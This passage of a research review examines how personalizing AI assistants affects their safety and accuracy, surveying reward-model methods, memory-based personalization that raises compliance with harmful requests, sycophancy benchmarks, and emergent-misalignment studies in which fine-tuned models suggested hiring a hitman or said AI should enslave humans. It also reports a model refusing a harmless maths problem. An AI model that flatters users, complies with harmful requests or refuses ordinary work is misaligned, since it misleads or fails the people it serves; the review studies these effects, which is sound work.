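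In the one-layer case that Wang and colleagues analyse, this method is close to the weighted-sum design, with thousands of activations serving as features. Ruth's preference weights are then the sum of the differences between her chosen and rejected answers, so reversing all her choices exactly reverses the adjustment. In the label-swapping test on full models, P-TTT changed its prediction in 78% of cases. The system can keep her comparisons and redo the update when she returns, or store one list of numbers for each updated layer.

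All of these methods need comparisons, which Ruth may not have made, but she does have years of newsletters. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a shared reward model to read one or a few samples of a person's writing, reason about their style, and score two candidate texts by how well they match it. They first had the model imitate reasoning written by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for scoring the right text higher, 0 for scoring it lower or equal, and −1 for a badly formatted answer. The right texts were either other pieces by the same author or copies with a few synonyms swapped in. The wrong ones included a language model's attempts to imitate the author.

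The resulting model matched much larger ones at this task, even for authors it had never seen. But the task measures whether a text sounds like Ruth, and people don't always want to read text in their own style. Ruth might want it for album reviews but not for tax advice.

### How well the methods predict people's choices

The table shows the accuracy of pooled and personalized reward models on new comparisons. Guessing would score 50%.

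| Choices made by | Comparisons from each new user | Pooled model | Personalized model | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,287 PRISM participants | about three conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% | Cai and colleagues |
| 40 annotators of Reddit summaries | 50 | 67.8% | 69.0% | Cai and colleagues |
| 2 simulated users | 4 | 49.9% | 75.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| 4 simulated users | 4 | 58.4% | 64.0% | Wang and colleagues |
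| 120 simulated users | 4 | 48.8% | 61.3% | Wang and colleagues |

Personalization improves predictions by about one percentage point for real people and by 6 to 25 points for simulated people. When Cai and colleagues built MRM on a newer reward model, it reached 65.2% and 69.6% on the first two datasets, but the pooled model didn't get the same upgrade. On PRISM, most of the other personalized methods they tested did no better than the pooled model.

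The simulations are easier than tests with real people in several ways. In the third row, one user always prefers the answer with the higher rating for helpfulness and the other always prefers the one with the higher rating for honesty. Their choices include no errors from boredom or misreading, and their preferences never change. The pooled model's 49.9% suggests that the two users disagree about most of the test pairs, so personalization has a lot of room to improve the predictions. Real people share many preferences, so a pooled model already predicts much of what they choose, and some of the rest is noise that no method could predict.

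Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the dataset has the same name. On Kim and Kim's version of the two-user test, a pooled model scored 62% and the swap-guided method scored about 63%. On Wang and colleagues' version, which used smaller language models and fewer comparisons per user, the pooled model scored 50% and the swap-guided method scored 51–53%.

The averages also hide large differences between people. For the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, MRM predicted only 38% of choices correctly, which is worse than guessing. Some of this is chance, because each person's test set contains only about three conversations, and the lowest scorers would look poorly served even if the method worked equally well for everyone. The figure also can't show how many of these people have minority tastes.

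*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test that isolates personal wishes more carefully. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that addressed those points and another that avoided them. Human raters scored coverage of the points at 4.8–4.9 out of 5 for the first kind of answer and 1.4–1.5 for the second.

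The best reward model result was 75.94%, by Gemini-3-Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development. But the models in the main test received no information about the user, so this result doesn't measure how well they learned anyone's taste. Ma and colleagues attribute it to the overlap between what individuals want and what most people consider a good answer. The raters also scored the rejected answers somewhat lower for general helpfulness (4.3–4.6, compared with 4.9–5.0 for the chosen answers), which may have helped the models tell them apart.

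Adding the user's history directly to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. It usually helped the models trained for personalization that Ma and colleagues built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, but mostly by only a few percentage points. When Gemini-3-Flash received the user's actual list of points, it picked the right answer 98–99% of the time, though the test favoured it because it had written the answers from those same lists. Still, the gap suggests that working out what a person wants is harder than judging whether an answer provides it.

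That is a reason to collect Ruth's own description of her taste as well as her choices. "Archaic, blunt and kind to nu metal" conveys a lot that four comparisons might miss. But descriptions also leave things out, as the PRISM survey showed.

Current methods can run on about four to eight comparisons from a new user and do somewhat better than a pooled model. There is no good evidence that so few are enough to learn a real person's unusual taste. In Cai and colleagues' tests, accuracy for new users kept improving as the users supplied more examples.

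### Learning a community's taste

The user in r(x, y, u) can also be a group. ComPO, a 2024 method, trains a language model on preferences collected from Reddit, adding the name of the subreddit (a forum devoted to one topic) to the model's input. The model learned communities' preferences better with the names than without them, and random names made it worse, which shows that the names carried useful information about taste. These results concern the language model that writes the answers, whereas most of the results above concern only reward models.

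If the system uses a community name, a new user doesn't need to make any comparisons. When Ruth joins a nu metal forum, for example, the system can immediately use what it learned from the members. The drawback is that everyone in the forum gets the same scores.

Other methods learn the groups from the data. PAL, which Cai and colleagues tested, learns a small set of typical preferences, or prototypes, and describes each user as a mixture of them. It could describe Ruth as partly a metal fan and partly a lover of old prose if other users had provided enough data to form both prototypes, and it would store only her share of each. PAL correctly predicted 61.5% of PRISM choices, about three percentage points below the pooled model. The forum members may have more in common than the average pair of PRISM participants, but these studies did not test a community defined by an unpopular taste.

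### From a score to the assistant's behaviour

There are three main ways Ruth's reward can affect the answers she reads. They differ in which weights they change, and so in where persona drift could occur.

| Route | What training changes | What the system stores for Ruth | What her next comparison changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking drafts | The reward model only | Her code, preference weights or comparisons | Which draft she receives |
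| One shared assistant that reads a user code | Assistant weights that everyone uses | Her code | Her code, and the shared weights if the developer retrains on it |
| A separate adapter | Added weights for Ruth only | The adapter | The adapter, after further training |

Ranking is best-of-N sampling with a personal score. It doesn't change the assistant's weights, so it can't cause drift there, but Ruth could still get more flattering answers if her reward model scores flattery highly. Ranking can also only choose from the drafts the assistant writes. If the assistant writes an archaic review once in a thousand attempts, a set of sixteen drafts will rarely include one.

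In the second route, the assistant takes Ruth's code as an extra input. Kim and Kim write the training objective as

average of r(x, y, z) − β × KL(assistant given x and z ‖ starting model given x).

They propose this without testing it. Training makes one set of weights behave differently for different codes. Afterwards, a new user needs only a code, and Ruth's later choices can update her code without changing anything else. But training has already changed the shared weights for everyone, including people who never gave feedback. ComPO works the same way, with the community's name as the code.

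The third route is to train an adapter on Ruth's scores, or directly on her comparisons with DPO. Unloading the adapter restores the original assistant completely, but the adapter affects every answer she gets while it is loaded.

In experiments with six general reward models, Ma and colleagues found that training a small assistant on the models' scores changed its performance more than using the scores to choose among its drafts. A larger model judged how well the answers met users' personal criteria. The untuned assistant averaged about 0.14 out of 1. Choosing the best of 16 drafts raised this to between 0.18 and 0.23, depending on the reward model. Training produced results from 0.08 to 0.33, so the best reward models helped more than they had in ranking, but the two worst made the assistant less useful than before. The training used no KL penalty, which probably made the bad outcomes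 worse.

Accuracy at predicting choices was a poor guide to which reward models would help. The least accurate of the six models came second in both experiments. The rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for ranking and 0.37 for training, but with so few models these figures are very uncertain. The experiments did not measure the personalization tax, any loss of safety or reasoning performance that comes with fitting one user's preferences.

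The reward can contain very little information compared with the number of weights it changes. MRM describes Ruth's taste with two numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 on two matrices in each of 32 layers, with each matrix 4,096 by 4,096, has about 4.2 million weights. Many different settings of those weights would give her equally good album reviews, but they could give different answers about her blood-pressure tablets.

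## Does personalizing an assistant make it less safe or less accurate?

Dong and colleagues named the personalization tax and made the most direct attempt to measure it. They trained reward models on users' choices, then checked whether the models could still tell safe answers from unsafe ones and good reasoning from bad. They compared eight methods. The two that aren't personalized are an existing general reward model and one trained on majority votes. The other six are a separate reward model for each user, P-RLHF, VPL, a shared model given a user ID in the prompt, a language model given three of the user's past comparisons, and group preference optimization (GPO). GPO trains a small add-on network to infer a user's preferences from a few examples.

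The users came from three datasets. In P-SOUPS, six simulated users hold opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and at least 30% of the users disagree with the majority on 98% of the pairs. In PersonalLLM, each of the eight simulated users is an existing reward model whose scores determine that user's choices. In the third dataset, five human annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. They agreed with the majority vote 81–87% of the time, which leaves little for personalization to add.

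### One user who disagrees with the rest

Dong and colleagues count someone as a minority user if their choices match the majority vote less than half the time. Their example is user 8 in PersonalLLM, who matches the majority only 33% of the time. The table shows how often each method predicted this user's choices correctly, next to its average accuracy for the other seven users.

| Method | User 8 | Other seven users |
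|---|---|---|
| GPO | 81% | 71% |
| One reward model per user | 71% | 82% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 60% | 47% |
| P-RLHF | 57% | 88% |
| General reward model, no further training | 40% | 65% |
| User ID in the prompt | 36% | 79% |
| Training on majority votes | 35% | 77% |
| VPL | 35% | 77% |

P-RLHF was the best method for the other seven users but only a little better than chance for user 8. GPO did best for user 8 but fell below 50% for two of the others. The method that puts past comparisons in the prompt did worse than guessing for half of the users, so its 60% may be luck. VPL's scores match the majority-vote model's to two decimal places for all eight users, as they would if its posterior had collapsed. Training a separate model for each user was the only method that predicted at least 70% of each user's choices. It also needs the most data from each person, and the researchers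 had thousands of comparisons to work with.

### What the tuning cost

To measure how much personalization weakens a reward model's judgment of safety and reasoning, Dong and colleagues took a model that was already good at both, tuned it on users' choices, and tested it on RewardBench. This benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
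|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Reddit summaries, one model per user | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| Reddit summaries, majority votes | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| PersonalLLM, one model per user | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| PersonalLLM, majority votes | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| P-SOUPS, one model per user | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| P-SOUPS, majority votes | 70% | 58% | 65% |

The individual models' largest drop, 20 points, was on ordinary chat. Their safety scores fell by at most 10 points and their reasoning scores by at most 7, although the paper's headline figure is a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. The shared model with user IDs lost more on P-SOUPS (22 points on safety and 30 on reasoning), but it predicted only 50% of users' choices, so its scores fell even though it hadn't learned users' tastes.

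The majority-vote models also did worse than the individual ones on all of these tests, which is evidence against the idea that personalization itself causes the damage. P-SOUPS users are split almost evenly, so the majority's choice on a given pair is close to arbitrary, and a model trained on those choices learns from contradictory labels. Ruth's choices may be unusual, but they are consistent with each other.

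Personalizing on the Reddit summaries did little harm, which Dong and colleagues attribute to low disagreement between annotators. But disagreement can't harm an individual model directly, because each model is trained on only one person's choices. The harm more likely depends on how far users' preferences are from what the starting model already rewards. The starting model predicted 65% of the Reddit choices, and individual tuning didn't change that. On P-SOUPS, individual tuning raised the figure from 51% to 66%. When users want opposite things, the starting model can't agree with all of them, so training has to reverse its scores for some. However, the datasets also differ in other ways, and training on summaries may simply have had little effect on how the model judged other kinds of answer.

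If safety falls as personalization moves an assistant further from its original behavior, personalizing for minority tastes should reduce safety more than personalizing for ordinary ones. The published results can't confirm this because they give one set of safety scores per dataset, with no separate scores for user 8.

The bigger limits are that the experiments used reward models built on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023, and never trained an assistant on the scores. A safety score of 82% means that the reward model preferred the worse answer in 18% of the test pairs, not that an assistant would give unsafe answers 18% of the time. Two of the three datasets were also synthetic. User 8, for example, is a reward model that disagrees with seven others, not a real person who loves nu metal. *PersonalLLM* (2024), the source of one of the datasets, lists the limited realism of its users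 among its weaknesses.

### Later tests on trained assistants

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this question in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*. They compared the assistant Mistral-7B with Janus, a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on preference data. Both received a factual question along with a user's preference about the answer. Janus failed to follow the preference 16% of the time, about 8 percentage points more than Mistral. When the prompt also contained irrelevant preferences, such as being a vegan, Janus got more of the facts wrong, while the other models' accuracy hardly changed. So fine-tuning on preferences had made this assistant worse at handling them.

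Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, are more optimistic. They fine-tuned newer assistants to write in users' styles, giving extra weight to the words that depended most on the user. On two general question-answering tests, these models scored 4 to 14 points higher than models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same material. They conclude that personalization doesn't compromise general ability. But they compared the personalized models only with each other, not with the original assistants, so both kinds could have become less accurate. They also didn't test safety.

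Fine-tuning itself, rather than anything specific to the person, might also cause a fall in safety after personal tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that training adapters on ordinary question-answering tasks had effects on safety that varied by model and dataset. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then rarer. By the end, two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, a 4-billion one was safer, and only a 1-billion one was less safe on average.

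Given these results, if Ruth's adapter refuses fewer dangerous requests than the original assistant, a developer can't assume her taste is the cause. They would first need to train a second adapter for just as long on ordinary modern reviews and find that it doesn't show the same drop in refusals.

### Leaving the weights alone

Most commercial assistants personalize without training. They store facts about a user and insert the relevant ones into the prompt. This can't cause drift in the weights, but it can still change how the assistant behaves.

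*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) tested this with a benchmark called PS-Bench. The researchers used five different memory systems to give five language models the conversation histories of ten fictional people. These histories were harmless, covering topics like hobbies, work and travel plans. The researchers then made harmful requests and compared the results with those from the same model without any memories.

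In the study, memory raised compliance with harmful requests by 15.8% to 243.7% in relative terms. The smallest increase was in GPT-4o-mini, which went from helping with 23.1% of the requests to 26.8%. The largest was in DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from 9.0% to 30.9%. These figures don't measure only grave dangers, because the requests vary a lot in seriousness. Some are for help with tax fraud, and one is a question about why the president is so stupid.

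Guo and colleagues call the cause "intent legitimation", meaning that the memories suggest an innocent reason for the request. In their example, an assistant that remembers a user's hikes takes a dangerous question about fire to be about campfires. Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money worries, and compliance rose mainly for harmful requests related to that theme. The theme wouldn't have mattered if any extra text in the prompt had the same effect. In the other, adding memories moved one model's activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones.

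Memory systems that store detailed episodes generally raised compliance more than Mem0, which stores more abstract facts. Mem0 had the smallest increase with four of the five models, but with GPT-4o a detailed system had a smaller one. The systems also organize and search their memories differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail. A controlled test would store the same events in both forms and change nothing else.

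A short reminder not to treat personal information as an excuse undid much of the damage. With one memory system, it cut GPT-4o-mini's compliance from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the rate without memory, so the model could evidently still refuse these requests.

Knowing the user can also make answers safer. In their survey *Personalization Meets Safety*, Luo, Han and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark in which information about users raised safety scores by 43.2% across seven sensitive domains. They argue that advice about medicine or money can be fine for one person and harmful for another. For example, an assistant that knows about Ruth's blood pressure can warn her against skipping her tablets. This result doesn't conflict with the one from PS-Bench, which tests whether an assistant refuses requests it should refuse from anyone.

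### Agreement, narrow advice and irrelevant details

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked at less dramatic changes. Their test, PRISK, gave 13 models a profile of the user, memories of past conversations, both or neither. A profile lists ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences. PRISK then measures three things:

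- **Irrelevant personalization:** whether the model drags in personal details that have nothing to do with the question.
- **Preference narrowing:** what share of the options that would be useful to this user the model mentions when it gives advice.
- **Sycophancy:** whether the model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

The table gives average scores for the 13 models. Higher is better in every column.

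| What the model received | Avoids irrelevant details | Mentions useful options | Resists sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 100 | 81 | 87 |
| Memories | 95 | 55 | 67 |
| Profile | 51 | 43 | 31 |
| Profile and memories | 54 | 40 | 25 |

The paper describes these changes as an average degradation of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These figures are differences in points between the first and last rows, so the last one doesn't mean that 61.7% of answers became sycophantic. Another language model scored the answers for irrelevant details and sycophancy from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the scores to 0–100. Six people checked a sample of the sycophancy judgements and agreed with about 85% of them.

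The models also differ a great deal. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini still scored 97 for avoiding irrelevant details, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.

The judge measured sycophancy by comparing each personalized answer with a general one and looking for movement toward the user's preferences. Part of the fall in the scores reflects opportunity, since an assistant that doesn't know what Ruth thinks has little chance to agree with her. But the answers did follow users' preferences, and 94.8% of them switched to the opposite side when the researchers reversed a user's stated preference. Following a preference could be good service when the user just wants help choosing, but it is harder to defend in PRISK's other sycophancy test, which uses stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with users who were clearly at fault 67.5%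 of the time. Adding a profile raised this by 19.5%, presumably percentage points.

Asking the models to consider whether they needed the personal information helped some scores much more than others. With both profile and memories, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 16 to 91, but its score for mentioning useful options rose only from 31 to 39. Removing an irrelevant detail, such as someone's age, is apparently easier than restoring the advice the model left out because of it. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20 to 48, still far below the 99.5 it scored without any personal information.

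### Right answers that become wrong

In PRISK, a profile lowered accuracy on standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge by at most 4.3%. Okite and colleagues found larger effects using a different measure. Of the questions each model answered correctly without a stated preference, GPT-4.1 got 5% wrong and Mistral-7B got 26% wrong when the prompt included a relevant one. This measure overstates the overall loss because it ignores questions that went from wrong to right. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had repeated the same prompt.

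Some of these failures occur because a preference for concise answers can make a model skip reasoning steps it needs on a hard question. Ruth wants short, blunt replies, so this could affect her even if the assistant's character stays the same. Okite and colleagues reduced the problem by having one model answer the question without seeing the preference and another rewrite the answer to suit the user. With Llama3-70B, the share of answers that were wrong or ignored the preference fell from 9.0% to 6.5%.

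In other cases the user's own words mislead the model. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, study questions that a model answers correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it, because the model shifts its answer toward something the user said earlier. They also had small language models act as students and learn facts from larger models. Students whose teachers used a personal history gave 10.5% fewer correct answers on average. No people took part, so it's unclear how much personalization would mislead human learners.

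Even a single fact about the user can change a model's performance. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) tested nine models with 31 user identities, each stated in one sentence added to the prompt, such as "I am Muslim" or "I am a senior citizen". When given an identity, one model refused a maths problem about renovating and selling a house because the question supposedly encouraged fraud. It had answered the same problem when the prompt didn't state one.

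The paper measures personalization bias as the typical distance between the results for one identity and the average over all identities. This bias ranged from 1.63 to 4.76 across three open models. A high score means that a model treats groups differently, but it doesn't measure whether personalization made the model worse overall. Stating an identity made GPT-3.5 safer and usually less accurate, whereas it tended to make GPT-4o more accurate.

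Vijjini and colleagues also found that some models took the user's identity for their own. One began a reply with "As a physically disabled person, I cannot answer". This confusion occurred in 92% of their checks when the prompt introduced the identity with "My identity is", but never when it used "You are a helpful assistant. I am". A prompt that only says "I love nu metal" could cause the same confusion.

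### Drift, lost ability or too much deference

No study here tests both weight-based and memory-based personalization on the same assistant and users, so the two can't be compared fairly. The evidence about memory is more direct because it comes from the behaviour of assistants, many of them fairly recent, while the evidence about weights comes mostly from reward models and small assistants. Deleting a profile restores the original assistant, as does unloading an adapter. But a loaded adapter also affects answers to questions for which a memory system would retrieve nothing.

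The memory studies don't show persona drift in the weights, because the weights never changed. PRISK's sycophancy results show misplaced deference. The models already tended to agree with users, and the profile supplied the views to agree with. PS-Bench shows something similar, with a model giving a familiar user the benefit of the doubt. But if a system puts the profile into every prompt, Ruth may not notice the difference between this deference and a more flattering character.

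The wrong answers in Okite and colleagues' tests look like lost ability when a demand for brevity cuts the reasoning short. When a model repeats the user's own mistake, as in Sun and colleagues' work, the error is better described as deference. The unequal treatment of identities looks instead like stereotyping, and it would be a problem even if every user's average score went up.

Dong and colleagues found that the reward model got worse at recognizing safe answers and good reasoning. This loss of ability would become persona drift only if a developer trained an assistant on the model's scores and that made the assistant more reckless, and the researchers didn't run that experiment.

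The closest finding to persona drift is that models can become less likely to refuse after harmless fine-tuning. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple linear test on a model's activations can still detect harmfulness after this happens. The model seems to retain the information but use it differently. However, refusal is only one behaviour, and a change in character should also affect others, such as honesty and flattery. Harmless training data also needn't express a taste, so the result can't show whether training on an unpopular taste does more harm than training on other harmless data.

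## Can training on harmless but unpopular tastes make a model misbehave?

Researchers first saw emergent misalignment in models trained on code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Every answer was code with a security flaw that no comment pointed out. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman when a user complained about a husband, and it said AI should enslave humans when a user asked for its philosophical thoughts.

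To measure this, the researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or whom it would invite to dinner. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and again for coherence, and the researchers excluded the incoherent answers. About 20% of the tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. When the researchers tuned the newer GPT-4.1, about 50% of its answers were misaligned.

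Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. In the third control, the model learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The broad misalignment did not appear, so the code alone can't explain it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the training examples imply. Hiding a flaw in someone's program suggests ill will, unlike supplying one on request.

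A 2025 experiment found that training a model on a harmless taste can be unsafe. The explanation above would lead us to expect the opposite, because there is no ill will to infer from such a taste.

### Out-of-tune recorder solos

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) began with misaligned models that had been trained on medical disinformation, lies, or examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). When asked about art, music or atmosphere, these models tended to name things that most people dislike. They were also more willing than ordinary models to state a preference at all. Woodruff wanted to know whether unpopular tastes could also lead to misalignment.

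To create the training data, Woodruff selected a short list of unpopular preferences and Claude Sonnet 4 extended it. Claude also wrote open questions about taste, with answers that expressed these preferences. In one example from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and it replies "Out-of-tune recorder solos". Woodruff's prompts to Claude never mentioned harmful behaviour. After supervised fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the questions from the insecure-code work 15.9% of the time on average, roughly a third of the rate for the same model fine-tuned on insecure code.

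Woodruff then varied the data in three ways:

- **Popularity:** a control dataset expressed popular preferences in the same contexts and just as forcefully.
- **Length:** longer answers gave the model room to explain its preference.
- **Intensity:** the longer answers came in mild and strong versions, for both popular and unpopular tastes.

Training on unpopular tastes caused misalignment even when the model expressed them mildly and explained them at length. Popular tastes caused notably less, and Tan and colleagues report no emergent misalignment from training on them, so learning to have favourites doesn't by itself make a model misaligned. The pattern also held in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B.

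Woodruff's conclusion that unpopularity is the cause is less certain. The list began with tastes that misaligned models had already expressed, so it isn't a fair sample of minority tastes. Nu metal has plenty of sincere fans, but probably few people love out-of-tune recorder solos. The unpopularity ratings also came from language models rather than people. Training on tastes that real minorities hold might have a weaker effect, or none.

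Woodruff points out that only the preferences themselves came from the misaligned models. Claude wrote the rest, and the effect appeared in two unrelated model families, so the selection does not mean that the misaligned models passed on a hidden signal.

### Excrement, swearing and dialect

The day after Woodruff's note, one of its readers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, on 200 ordinary questions with correct answers that mention excrement (Bostock, 2025, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*). For example, when asked how a farmer might improve crop yields, the assistant recommends manure. Bostock then sampled 200 answers to each of the eight test questions. Harmful answers were rare but clearly more common than from the original model. One expressed a wish to hack into government systems, and another encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products.

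Owain Evans, a co-author of the insecure-code study, commented that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself cause 1–2% misalignment on these questions. Bostock therefore trained a control on the same questions with normal answers, and it produced fewer harmful outputs. But the scatological answers started with a loss of about 6 nats, compared with about 3 for the normal ones, and both ended near 1. The model initially gave each token of the scatological answers a typical probability of about 1 in 400, compared with about 1 in 20 for the normal answers, so training on the scatological answers had to change the model more. The same problem probably affects Woodruff's comparison, since a model should assign lower probability to unpopular tastes than to popular ones.

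The follow-up *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* offers some evidence that surprise isn't the whole explanation. It rewrote Bostock's answers in the language of non-dual mysticism, so that a farmer spreading manure became consciousness fertilizing itself as earth. These answers were even more surprising to the model, with a starting loss of about 7 nats, but training on them didn't produce the same level of misalignment. They were still about excrement, but they sounded like someone on a spiritual retreat instead of someone crude.

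Training on profanity had similar results. Hunter (2025), in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, had a language model add profanity to about 2,000 factual answers on Wikipedia topics without changing the facts, then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on them. The judge gave many of the trained model's answers very low scores, but when Hunter read the 75 lowest-rated ones, only 10 were clearly malicious and 2 more were merely selfish. Most of the rest sounded like a person who swears a lot. For instance, one reply rudely demanded that a bored user say exactly what was boring, and the judge rated it 0 out of 100. A model trained on the polite versions gave no malicious answers.

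That is a real change of persona, though a milder one than in the insecure-code models. It also exposes a bias in the measurements. Hunter had noticed that the first judge marked down harmless answers for their language, and had switched to a new judge with instructions to ignore profanity, but this only reduced the bias.

Training on dialect seems to have a different effect. Hunter also trained a model to answer the same kind of Wikipedia questions in African American Vernacular English. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a draft follow-up, lists this model as aligned. If that result holds, a model can write very differently from the usual assistant without becoming misaligned. But the evidence is weak because Hunter trained each model only once. A reader on *megasilverfist's Shortform*, where Hunter posts research plans, recalled that results can vary significantly between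 runs that differ only in their random seed.

In Ruth's case, "thou" and "hath" look more like dialect than swearing. Her liking for blunt replies is harder to classify, because efficient and contemptuous people can both give curt answers.

### How much depends on the judge

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, as part of a wider critique of the field. They trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, one on 5,000 of Woodruff's exchanges and one on 200 scatological ones, then collected 150 answers to each of the eight questions. After the taste training, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned, compared with 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after the scatological training. With samples of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

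The researchers then scored the same answers in several ways. The results can depend on which judge is used. They can also depend on whether a score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned, because the cutoff is a score below 30 and judges tend to give round numbers. One way around the cutoff problem is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, since this average rarely lands on exactly 30.

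| Judge and rule | Misaligned after taste training | After scatological training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 30 doesn't count | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, 30 counts | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, 30 doesn't count | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, 30 counts | 12.9% | 7.2% |

The highest figure for the taste data is more than three times the lowest, so it is pointless to compare Woodruff's 15.9% with Gupta and colleagues' 5.9%. The models also differ. Comparisons made with a single judge, such as Woodruff's between popular and unpopular tastes, are less affected, because a judge that is too strict should be too strict with both.

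That defence fails if the judge is biased against odd answers, as Hunter's was against swearing. Several of the eight questions ask for opinions, and a model with unusual tastes may give odd but harmless answers, such as naming strange dinner guests. The judge's instructions don't encourage leniency either. They begin by saying that the model might be harmful and end by stressing that no harmful case should be missed. Someone would need to read the answers from Woodruff's models, as Hunter did with the profane ones, and count how many are dangerous and how many are just eccentric.

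Gupta and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model lost capability. Fine-tuning can damage what a model learned earlier, including its safety training, without giving it a new character. Their experiment shows signs of damage, since 282 of the 1,200 answers they collected after the taste training failed the coherence test, compared with 161 after the scatological training. The test filters out the worst answers, but a model that fails it nearly a quarter of the time may also be giving poor advice in the answers that pass.

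In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models on bad answers that people had written naturally. Misalignment and incoherence rose together in those models, and an internal feature linked to the usual emergent misalignment was not very active. The researchers concluded that this was probably a different phenomenon. Models trained on unpopular tastes could show a mixture of both, and testing their general ability before and after training would show whether they do.

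Gupta and colleagues say that their rates of misbehavior could equally well reflect eroded safeguards, lost capability or a changed persona. They propose using these rates as a baseline for what harmless but unusual data can do. The rates are comparable to the 4% that another team measured after training on insecure code, so anyone who wants to show that malicious data has a distinct effect needs to find a rate above that baseline. However, Gupta and colleagues give no rate for a model trained on popular tastes, so their replication can't confirm that unpopularity caused the misbehavior.

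The evidence supports the direction of Woodruff's finding better than its size. In two models, training on unpopular tastes did more harm than training on popular ones expressed in the same way. Whether this is called emergent misalignment or damage matters less to someone in Ruth's position than to researchers, because a dangerous answer is dangerous either way. If unusual data weakens safeguards just because it is unusual, people with minority tastes would still bear more of the risk.

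### Unpopular, perverse or unhelpful

Even if the effect is real, Woodruff's training answers differ from popular ones in at least three ways: they are unpopular, they sound like something a contrarian would say to get a reaction, and they are useless as recommendations.

The first explanation is that a model learns to depart from what most people approve of, in morals as well as music. A commenter on Woodruff's note argues that judgements about art and about right and wrong have a similar structure, so training against one may also change the other. This would be the worst case for personalization, because the rarity of Ruth's taste would itself create the risk.

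The second explanation is that the model adopts a perverse character who gives strange answers on purpose. Tan and colleagues' results support a similar explanation. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, then removed it for testing. Misalignment fell substantially, even with the taste data. They argue that a model otherwise interprets the strange answers as malicious, and that the instruction accounts for the malice, so training doesn't have to build it into the model's general character.

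The comparison of different instructions used insecure code, not tastes, so another instruction might have worked just as well here. But the models still expressed the unpopular tastes without the instruction, so it hadn't simply stopped them from learning those tastes. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found much the same with a stronger combination of defences. GPT-4.1 picked up fewer unpopular preferences, but its tastes remained less mainstream than the original model's, so a model can evidently have odd tastes without having a bad character.

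According to the third explanation, the model learns to give people answers they can't use. Woodruff says the answers don't frustrate the user, because the questions are open and any answer would do. That seems too generous, since people who ask for someone's favourite music are often hoping for something to listen to, and out-of-tune recorder solos don't give them that. If this explanation is right, the taste data is more like insecure code than it first appears, because both train an assistant to let its user down.

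Another comment under Woodruff's note proposes experiments that could distinguish between these explanations. A developer could train a model to admit its unpopular tastes sheepishly. The user in the training conversations could ask for something that most people dislike but the model enjoys. Or the conversations could take place on a doom-metal forum, where praise for funeral doom (a very slow, mournful metal) is normal and praise for Taylor Swift looks like a provocation. The table shows whether each explanation predicts misalignment in each case.

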